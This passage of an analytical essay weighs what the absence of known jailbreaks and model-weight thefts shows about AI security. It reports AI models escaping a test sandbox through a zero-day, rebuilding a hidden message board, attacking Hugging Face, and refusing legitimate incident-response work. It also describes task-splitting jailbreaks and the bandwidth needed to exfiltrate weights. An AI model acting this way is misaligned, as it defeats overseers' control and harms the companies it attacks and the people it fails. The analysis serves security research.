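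A finding can also become more serious when the baseline changes. A method that draws only harmless answers from one model may draw harmful ones when the developer puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards. A low score is therefore a reason to postpone a repair while keeping the finding on record.

### Pliny's claims and announced secrets

The best-known claim against Fable 5 came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user with a record of jailbreaking AI models. Soon after the release, Pliny said on X that several AI agents working together had gotten Fable 5 to produce useful material on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny shared screenshots and what Pliny said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

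Anthropic disputed both the outputs and the claim that the method was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, that this is possible with nearly every language model, and that it does not disable the separate classifiers. The distinction between the model's refusals and the classifiers is accurate, but it also means that Anthropic would not count a successful attack on the refusals as a failure unless the result was dangerous enough. An outsider who sees only screenshots cannot judge whether it was.

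Anthropic, Axios and PBS trace the recall to Amazon, but Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, attributes it to Pliny's post. Hall's company, 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells testing tools. It ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the first day, and 11 worked, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the test short, so 11 is a minimum.

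In July, Pliny announced a universal technique and said it would stay private for the time being. On 1 September, Anthropic still reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5. That does not refute Pliny's claim, because a technique that nobody uses or submits leaves no evidence. A method known only to its finder may also score zero for discoverability on the scale, and in Anthropic's example a critical jailbreak is both universal and easy to discover. A universal jailbreak kept private might therefore not count as "critical" even if Anthropic knew about it.

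An announcement like this is close to the cheap talk described earlier, since anyone can claim to have a secret method. It is still some evidence if people who have such a method are more likely to announce one than people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-known jailbreaker has a 10% chance of having a universal technique, a 50% chance of announcing it if they have one, and a 10% chance of bluffing if they don't. An announcement then raises the chance that they have one to about 36%, and silence lowers it to about 6%. Someone with a reputation for real jailbreaks has more to lose by bluffing, which makes their announcement more credible.

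An intelligence service or a criminal group would almost never announce a method it meant to use, so its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the same calculation does not work. Announcing a technique also gives the developer a reason to search for it. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks, and if Pliny developed the technique on Fable 5 itself, the attempts may have been in that data. In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, an announcement lowers the technique's persistence, so someone saving it for an attack would have good reason to keep quiet.

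Attackers sometimes tell each other about a claimed success without telling the developer. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Russian-language user of a dark web forum who claimed on 10 June, one day after the release, to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt. The user may have gained little, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and its cyber classifiers work separately from them. But a developer's attack record would not include such a post unless someone was watching the forum.

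Pliny could have made the July claim much more convincing without publishing the technique. A neutral judge could have chosen a set of blocked tasks, and Pliny could have returned the model's answers. Anthropic could then have confirmed from its logs that the answers came from Fable 5, though it would probably have learned the technique by doing so.

### The record from July to December

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It published the next full set of test results with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or another recent model, Opus 5. In June, Anthropic had claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The new claim is weaker, because a universal jailbreak that is hard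 to find or use might not be critical.

Outside testers did look for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on it and found none. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks on narrower tasks, and how many of these count depends on the rule:

| Rule | Breaks |
|---|---|
| The testers reported it | 11 |
| Anthropic's policy did not allow the whole task | 10 |
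| The session ended with a working exploit | 4 |
| Fable 5.1 produced the exploit without another model | 0 |

In the ten cases, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In the four that worked, a less capable model supplied the critical steps that turned the pieces into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well by themselves. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing, but testing this prediction would require giving a weaker model the same four tasks. The count of zero is the most relevant one for judging Fable 5.1 alone, but a real attacker can use any number of models, so the count of four is more relevant for judging what an attacker can achieve.

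Other tests of Fable 5.1 gave similar results. The testing company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which also ran the June bounties, obtained useful information on two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and on none of 100 plainly harmful ones. By the rule of three, it could still get useful information on up to 3% of similar harmful questions. Anthropic's own automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The independent study described earlier found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but it tested the models without their classifiers.

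The rules had also changed since June. Fable 5.1 allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form in which people write programs. It still blocks the search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Anthropic says Amazon's report centred on requests to read code and find its flaws. Such requests were grounds for a recall in June, the target of a special classifier in July and permitted in September. One of Trajectory Labs' 11 reports dropped out of the count for this reason. A comparison of jailbreak counts between June and September would therefore partly measure the change in policy.

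Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, in which the public gets a version with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for the version without them. The tests of Fable 5.1 are evidence about Fable 5.2 only to the extent that the two models have similar safeguards.

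On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that nobody at the company was answering emails about it. The researcher and colleagues from a software security centre had described several ways around the chatbots' protections in July. This is one side's account, and the methods may get past a chatbot's refusals without reaching anything the classifiers guard. If the account is accurate, it shows how a working method can be missing from a developer's count even when the person who found it wants to report it.

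### What the launch tests predicted

The June tests correctly indicated that Fable 5 would resist jailbreaks much better than earlier models. Anthropic's automated attacker completed about an eleventh as many tasks against it as against Opus 4.8, and about an eighth as many of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks worked. 0DIN's test was shorter, but it used different attacks and Anthropic did not run it, so its similar result adds some support.

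They also predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks. The public bounty had produced two, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses. The closest warning of what Amazon would find came from ALICE, one of the smaller outside testers. ALICE could not complete any of its assigned tasks but noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. The system card mentions this in one sentence, which would be easy to read as a minor complaint beside the larger result.

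Judging by the public record, the prediction that a universal jailbreak would be hard to find has held up, but the early evidence for it was limited. When Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered one, the model had been released three weeks earlier, but the public had been able to attack it for only about three days. The two months from July to September were a better test.

Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red teams. UK AISI's results fit that expectation for long tasks, where it had only partial success after about two days of work, but not for single questions, where it bypassed the safeguards within hours.

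None of the tests could show how the government would react to a borderline result. Anthropic had built most of them around plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system, but Amazon's researchers asked for something defenders do every day. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If Anthropic and the government use that time to agree on how to treat borderline requests, the next such disagreement could come before a release.

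## What the absence of a known theft of leading AI models shows

Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights could run the model without its safety classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a leading developer's unreleased model weights. But nobody keeps a complete register of such thefts, and a developer that discovered one might not announce it.

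Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sending it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. The public learned of both leaks because someone published the weights, which a spy service would have no reason to do.

People have also got some of the benefits of leading models without copying them. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six AI firms based in China of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Outsiders also gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with the help of information from a breach at Mercor,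 a recruitment company. According to Tom's Hardware, they gave it only simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut them off. Such tasks would not appear in a log of dangerous requests.

### What a thief would gain

The weights contain most of what a developer has paid for in training. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, expected training runs to soon cost more than the Stuxnet attack, if they did not already, and put the reported cost of that attack at around a billion dollars (*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from around the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025). A thief with enough chips could run many copies of the model, and the developer could not monitor them or cut off the thief's access. The developer also could not withdraw the stolen model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's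 order in June.

A thief copies a model's weights, so the developer still has them and its service carries on as before. The developer can learn of the theft only by noticing the intruder, the transfer or the copy in use.

The developer's best chance of catching a theft is during the transfer, because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second could carry that in under half an hour, but such a large outgoing transfer would be unusual in a place where hardly anyone needs to move the weights.

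### Which thieves would have become known

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 attack routes, including software flaws, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, break-ins at data centres, and bribed or threatened employees. It also sorts attackers into five categories and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching category.

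| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person with several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million |
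| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion |

The absence of a known theft is fairly good evidence that attackers in the first two categories have not managed to steal a leading model. There are many such attackers, they would like money or fame, and they would find it hard to use a huge model quietly. The evidence is weaker for criminal syndicates, because a developer might pay a ransom and keep silent. It is also weaker for states, which have the chips to run a stolen model in secret and the discipline to say nothing.

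Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that criminals have stolen a leading model and a separate 20% chance that a state has. If 80% of criminal thefts would be public by now, the lack of any report lowers the chance of a criminal theft to about 5%. If only 10% of state thefts would be public, the chance of a state theft falls only to about 18%. The record is even weaker evidence that a state *could not* steal a model, because some capable states may not have tried.

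The number of routes also limits what failed attempts can prove. If each of the 38 routes independently had a 98% chance of resisting a particular attacker, there would be a 46% chance that all of them would resist. A developer might have a long log of failed attempts on its public servers but no record of anyone approaching its suppliers.

Developers do not claim that they can stop the most capable states. Brundage wrote that the companies acknowledged this, and that some were working towards that ability while others were not aiming for it. In May 2025, Anthropic said that the security measures it was introducing with Claude Opus 4 were meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. When it revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that the fifth security level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security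 agencies. Outsiders who treat the lack of a known theft as proof that states cannot get in are therefore more confident than the companies.

### A theft that might work only once

A state might also have a way to steal a leading model and not have used it yet. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this could happen. It is a story about one possible future, so it offers an argument about a state's incentives but no evidence of what any state has done.

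In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has reached RAND's third security level by mid-2026. Chinese intelligence believes that it could steal the weights with help from its spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would detect the theft and improve its security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one, knowing that OpenBrain might become too secure to steal from in the meantime. They wait, and OpenBrain has no theft to report until early 2027, when they steal a stronger model.

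A state with access to a developer's systems can steal the current model or wait for a better one. Axelrod and Iliev's threshold model describes this choice, except that here the target becomes more valuable with time. Suppose next year's model is worth three times as much to the state as this year's. If the state has no preference for an early gain, waiting a year is better when it has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping its access. But if those odds and the yearly increase in value never changed, the state would never act, because waiting another year would always be better. A state that waits must therefore expect a reason to stop, such as a war, an improvement in the developer's security, or a model so useful for AI research that having it early matters more than having its successor.

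There are several reasons to think a state would steal a model sooner rather than wait. A stolen model soon becomes outdated. Brundage estimated that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of model, so one theft would give a short lead over the best rival, though the benefit would last longer for a state whose own developers were further behind. A spy service may also lose its access by accident, when the developer replaces equipment or an employee changes jobs. And a state that expected to copy weights unnoticed would not need to choose between models, since it could take each new one as it appeared.

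A theft might also be discovered when someone uses the stolen model. People who tried the model that leaked from Mistral's customer noticed how closely it resembled Mistral's own before the company confirmed the leak, but they could try it only because it was online. An intelligence service could keep a stolen model on its own computers and use it to analyse documents or write software, and the developer would never see its answers. Even a resemblance between public models would now be hard to interpret. A Chinese model that answered like Claude might contain stolen weights, but it might also have been trained on Claude's answers, and the agencies' accusation makes the second explanation easy to believe. The Allies had the same difficulty in 1943, when a leak that seemed to come from one cipher could have come from a weaker code carrying the same information.

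These objections make it less likely that a state would hold a way in for long without using it, but they don't all favour the defender. If a state with a way in would probably use it soon, the lack of a known theft means either that no state has a way in or that a theft has gone unnoticed or unannounced. The lack of a known theft is more reassuring if organisations reliably notice intruders, and several intrusions in 2026 provide some evidence about whether they do.

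### The successful path among 17,000 events

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an intrusion between 9 and 13 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack. The agents got in using a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing system. From one processing machine, they gained wider control, collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets.

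The log of the attacker's actions had more than 17,000 entries. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives the later figure of 17,600 actions and reports Hugging Face's finding that most of them failed. Together, the actions still compromised several clusters. If, say, 50 of them had mattered, a defender could have reported truthfully that 99.7% achieved nothing. An attack success rate counted per action would have looked excellent despite the intrusion.

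So many failures also make the important entries hard to find. At 30 seconds per event, a person would need about 140 hours to read 17,000 events once, and some of the activity was a decoy. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events from the log, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face had also used AI to first notice the intrusion. A language model sorts the alerts from its security systems, and the alarm came from connecting several related signals. No single alert had to be conclusive, which is a point in favour of modern monitoring. But the attacker still had time to spread over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

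Hugging Face began the investigation with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they unexpectedly refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which it could run on its own computers. Safeguards that make a model harder to misuse had slowed the investigation of an attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, gives the fuller technical account.

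On 16 July Hugging Face still did not know that the models that had attacked it were OpenAI's. During a test of hacking ability, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. The test setup was meant to block access to the open internet, but the models got through by exploiting a zero-day in Artifactory, software that OpenAI used to supply them with code packages.

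OpenAI's own record of these events is at least as instructive as Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had compromised Artifactory and were using it as a message board. OpenAI found out because the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. It cleared the board, fixed the flaw by 6 July and resumed training, believing it had solved the problem. Two days later the agents had rebuilt the board by a completely different method, and went on to attack Hugging Face. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement, and its employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 July.

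So for at least several days, OpenAI, a leading developer, did not recognise that its models were attacking another company from inside its test environment. Nothing suggests that any weights left OpenAI, and a monitor that missed a stream of commands could still catch a copy of a model, which is far larger. But the episode is a reason to doubt that a developer's silence means nothing has crossed its boundary, especially since a spy service would presumably try harder to stay hidden than a model trying to finish a test.

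### A startup inside Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the US government's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. The agents entered through other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral says the material they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

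Anthropic confirmed the entry but gave a different account of its importance. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) adds that, according to the company, the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

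If Cathedral had given up after those days, its work would have added an accurate entry to a clean record, but that entry would have contained no information about the route that worked in under 12 hours. A developer that cites failed attacks should therefore say which routes the attackers tried.

Each side had an interest in its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, and its draft report presented the findings as a wake-up call for American business. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the findings' significance for national security, had not fully followed the bug bounty's rules, and had not disclosed everything it did in Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids who have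 just started a company" could do it, the Chinese might not be far behind (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software to its systems, but Anthropic could have done better.

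The official's comparison conflates entering a personnel system with copying weights. These are very different, and Cathedral's result does not show that anyone could copy weights. The information could still help a state with some of the other routes on RAND's list. Salaries and internal messages would help a spy service decide which employees to approach, and payroll records gave German investigators one of their best clues about the Polish codebreakers in 1939.

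Anthropic also said that it had no evidence of anyone besides Cathedral exploiting the flaws. The value of that statement depends on how much its monitoring would have detected, which Cathedral's intrusion accidentally tested. Monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. If the monitoring had, hypothetically, an independent 20% chance of flagging each action, an intruder who took ten actions would set off at least one alert 89% of the time, but one who took two would do so only 36% of the time. Comparing the alerts with a full list of Cathedral's actions would give the real detection rate. Anthropic has complained that Cathedral did not disclose everything, which suggests that Anthropic lacks such a list.

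### A vault for the weights

Brundage argues that developers can protect weights well enough to matter, even if they cannot protect everything else. He calls people who think that stopping sophisticated states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile, "security doomers". He accepts most of their premises: attackers need to succeed only once, AI systems depend on many suppliers, and a company that tightened its security alone could fall behind its competitors. He doubts that anyone can keep research ideas secret for long, because an employee can memorise one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

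Weights are different because they are enormous and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Users and most researchers only send requests and receive answers. A data centre could therefore restrict its network traffic to approved kinds and volumes, and require several people to agree before any weights leave. If it let out no more than ten gigabytes of unexplained data a day, copying a two-terabyte file of weights would take 200 days, by which time the model would probably have lost much of its value. Without such a limit, an intruder who went unnoticed for four days, about as long as the July attack on Hugging Face lasted, could copy the same file at six megabytes a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

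The events of 2026 support part of this argument. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral got into its business systems but did not reach the weights, as one would expect if the company guards them separately. This is modest support, because it is unclear whether Cathedral tried to reach them once inside. OpenAI's experience counts against a different part. Its test environment also relied on a restricted channel to the outside, and the models got out by finding an unknown flaw in the software that ran the channel. A limit on the volume of data leaving would still have made it hard to move a large file, if the limit did not depend on the same software.

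Brundage also points to secrets that people already protect successfully. No terrorist has destroyed a city with a stolen nuclear weapon, and the companies that certify websites routinely keep safe a small number of private keys that would be worth billions to a thief. The absence of known thefts is better evidence in these cases than it is for AI models, because a theft is more likely to be noticed. A stolen warhead would be missing from its store. Stealing a key can leave the original in place, as stealing model weights can, but to profit from the key the thief has to present forged certificates to other people's computers, where somebody may notice them, whereas a state can profit from a stolen model without showing it to anyone.

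He aims to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them, which is easier than making theft impossible. If an operation costs $1 billion and has a one-in-four chance of success, a state would pay $4 billion on average for each successful theft. A state that could train an equivalent model for $2 billion would do better to train it. The comparison is less reassuring for a state that lacks the chips for training or cannot wait, because theft may be its only way to get the model in time.

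Brundage wrote that developers' current efforts would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. Many experts consider confidential computing essential. It is meant to protect data even while a computer is working on it, but by his account it did not yet work at the scale of a leading model, and nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers.

One proposal is to have well-funded teams try repeatedly to get model weights out of protected data centres. Their failures would be much better evidence of security than the lack of a known theft, because the teams would be trying to get the weights themselves and would report it if they succeeded.

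## How bounties, planted flaws and measured attack costs improve the record

Defenders can design tests whose failed attacks are easier to interpret, even though they cannot make a spy service report its thefts. They can run the same attacks against several systems, measure what a successful attack costs, pay people to report attacks that work, and plant known flaws to see whether testers find them.

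### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, compared how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 basic techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

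FAR.AI tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If the attack worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. Anthropic's first bounty required answers to all ten of its questions. FAR.AI's threshold was easier for attackers to meet, so a model that withstands every attack has passed a harder test.

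| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The average cost is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The random search therefore cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

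The successes against Grok and Gemini make the failures against the other two models much more informative. A test of Fable 5 alone could not have ruled out that all 1,500 attacks were useless. If Fable 5 had been as weak as Gemini, where 1.8% of random attacks worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would have been about one in 77 million. Few comparisons in earlier sections had enough successful attacks to support such a firm conclusion.

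FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly the same conditions. It tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and set a shorter maximum length for Gemini's answers. It first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so this difference strengthens the result for those two models.

The cost of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker has to do. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok. The technical report's fuller estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and adds the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, is $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screen would pay $954. For Gemini, the fuller estimate ranges from $307 to $581 depending on the area, so the claim that it broke for under $300 holds only for the simple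 average. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried.

The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The technical report contradicts this, because neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What "held" means

Cost per success can't be calculated when there are no successes. Timm and colleagues therefore used the rule of three, calculating the cost as if the search had produced three successes, the most that is plausible after a search that found none. The resulting $14,200 is the same for every model and area without a success, including Grok's biology result. It depends on the size of the search as much as the strength of the model. A search twice as large that also found nothing would double the figure, even though the models had not changed.

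The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on what an attacker would spend on average to succeed, although the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of random attacks worked, an attacker would need 333 attempts on average but would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also applies only to attackers who draw from the same pool of techniques in the same way. In biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version, the random search found no universal jailbreak, but ten of the expert's 500 attacks were universal. An attacker with a new idea differs even more from the test conditions. FAR.AI built its attacks around 23 core strategies, so for such an attacker the relevant record is 23 failed strategies rather than 1,000 failed attacks. By the exact form of the rule of three, up to 12% of similar strategies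 could still work.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. In the same month that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the model within hours. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tried only ready-made attacks.

FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand and confirmed 246 jailbreaks, of which the automatic grader had missed 58, or 23.6%. In biology it missed a third. If it missed a third of every biology attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The errors are probably not spread so evenly, because the grader credited ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed 11%.

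The grader's miss rate for the best-defended models is unknown, because the hand-checked sample contained no jailbreaks among its 200 answers from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers that passed were accurate.

FAR.AI calls its result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety". It promised to add new models as companies released them, but in November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the July results. Gray Swan, which runs public jailbreaking contests, has compared newer models. On tests of chemical and biological misuse, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Single-attempt rates are a poor measure of how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. Even at 1.4%, though, 50 independent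 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effort of an attack in time instead of money. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model. Finding one in the later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

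This measure avoids some of the problems of a clean record because the testers continue until they succeed. If they had stopped after six hours, the later model would have had a clean record, and a reader would not have known whether it could resist attack for another hour or a year. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

One success per model is a small sample. If two models were equally strong and a break were equally likely in every minute of testing, the times to break them would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in twenty, by chance. The stronger evidence of progress is that breaking the second model required a new attack, while the known one worked on the first.

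Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk. According to Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a developer that reports only its best-defended topic could give a very misleading picture of the whole model.

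The institute's 2026 results are harder to compare. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In June, the team got single answers from Fable 5 within a few hours but could not reliably complete long attacks. The six-hour result does not show that safeguards had become weaker since the seven-hour result in the earlier comparison, because the requests were about hacking instead of biology and the newspaper did not say whether the method was universal.

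Davies says his team also developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the team had become twice as fast, six hours in 2026 would correspond to 12 hours of its earlier work. So a defence could improve every year while the time needed to break it stayed the same. To separate improvements in defence from improvements in attack, a team could attack an old model again with its current methods, if the old safeguards were still running.

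Expert hours are only part of the resources an attack requires. The newspaper's reporter watched four experts send thousands of automated prompts to a model before it gave instructions for making anthrax. Such a session uses little of the experts' time but a lot of computing, and it depends on software that someone had to write first. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, took months to develop. A useful report would list development time, time spent on the particular model and computing cost separately.

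### What silence says about the price of an attack

Measured costs show how hard it is to find an attack, but not whether somebody already has one and is keeping it secret. A bounty gives that person a reason to reveal it. In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed that software makers offer a reward that rises until somebody reports a flaw. The size of the reward when the next report arrives would then measure how secure the software is.

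A person with a working attack gains by reporting it if the reward is greater than the attack's value to them. If nobody claims a reward of $25,000, either nobody has an eligible attack, or everyone who has one values it at more than $25,000, does not know about the offer, or does not trust it. An unclaimed reward is therefore evidence about the price of an attack, but it can't show that no attack exists.

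Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that someone holds a universal jailbreak. This combines a 20% chance that the holder is a researcher who would sell it for $20,000, a 6% chance that it is a criminal who would want $100,000, and a 4% chance that it is a spy service that would not sell. If a well-known offer of $25,000 brings no report, that rules out the researcher, and the chance that someone holds a jailbreak falls from 30% to 12.5%. An unclaimed offer of $150,000 would also rule out the criminal and lower the chance to 5.4%. A higher reward could not lower it further, because only the spy service would be left.

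A secret that many people share is easier to buy. If ten people in a criminal group know a method, and each has an independent 10% chance of selling it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If nobody offers to sell, that is therefore better evidence against a method shared by a group than against one known to a single person.

People who have not yet found an attack have to decide whether to look for one. The universal jailbreak against one version of Anthropic's classifiers took 100 hours, which is $10,000 worth of time at $100 an hour. A tester who expects a one-in-four chance of finding a jailbreak and being paid for it would need a reward of more than $40,000 to justify the search. If the reward is $25,000 and nobody reports a jailbreak, the reason might be only that skilled people had better-paid work. Some would search anyway for the reputation or out of curiosity, so the organiser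 should report how many experienced people took part and for how long.

Anthropic limited its $25,000 bounty of May 2025 to people it had invited and to universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. A method that worked only for hacking would not have qualified. Later that month Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public platforms and that worked for biological threats. Such reports can add a method to the record even if its inventor never meant to report it.

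In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). This is almost seven times Anthropic's 2025 maximum, but the two rewards may be for different kinds of flaw. In a software company's bounty, a critical flaw is usually one that lets an intruder into its systems, and a jailbreak may not qualify. If it doesn't, an unclaimed $172,000 reward would not be evidence of the price of a jailbreak.

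Raising a reward can test whether people are holding back attacks they have already found. If reports arrive soon after an increase, some people probably had attacks that they valued at more than the old reward and less than the new one. The increase might instead have prompted them to start searching, but a report that arrives within a day or two is unlikely to come from weeks of new work.

The disadvantage of Schechter's rising reward is that it gives people who have found an attack a reason to delay reporting it. If they expect the reward to double in a year, and value later money as much as money now, waiting is better when there is more than an even chance that the attack will still work and nobody else will have reported it. Software flaws in RAND's collection survived at a rate of about 87% a year, which would favour waiting. Jailbreaks probably do not last as long, because developers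 keep updating their safeguards. Competition also shortens the wait, since a tester who thinks ten others are close to the same discovery will report it at once.

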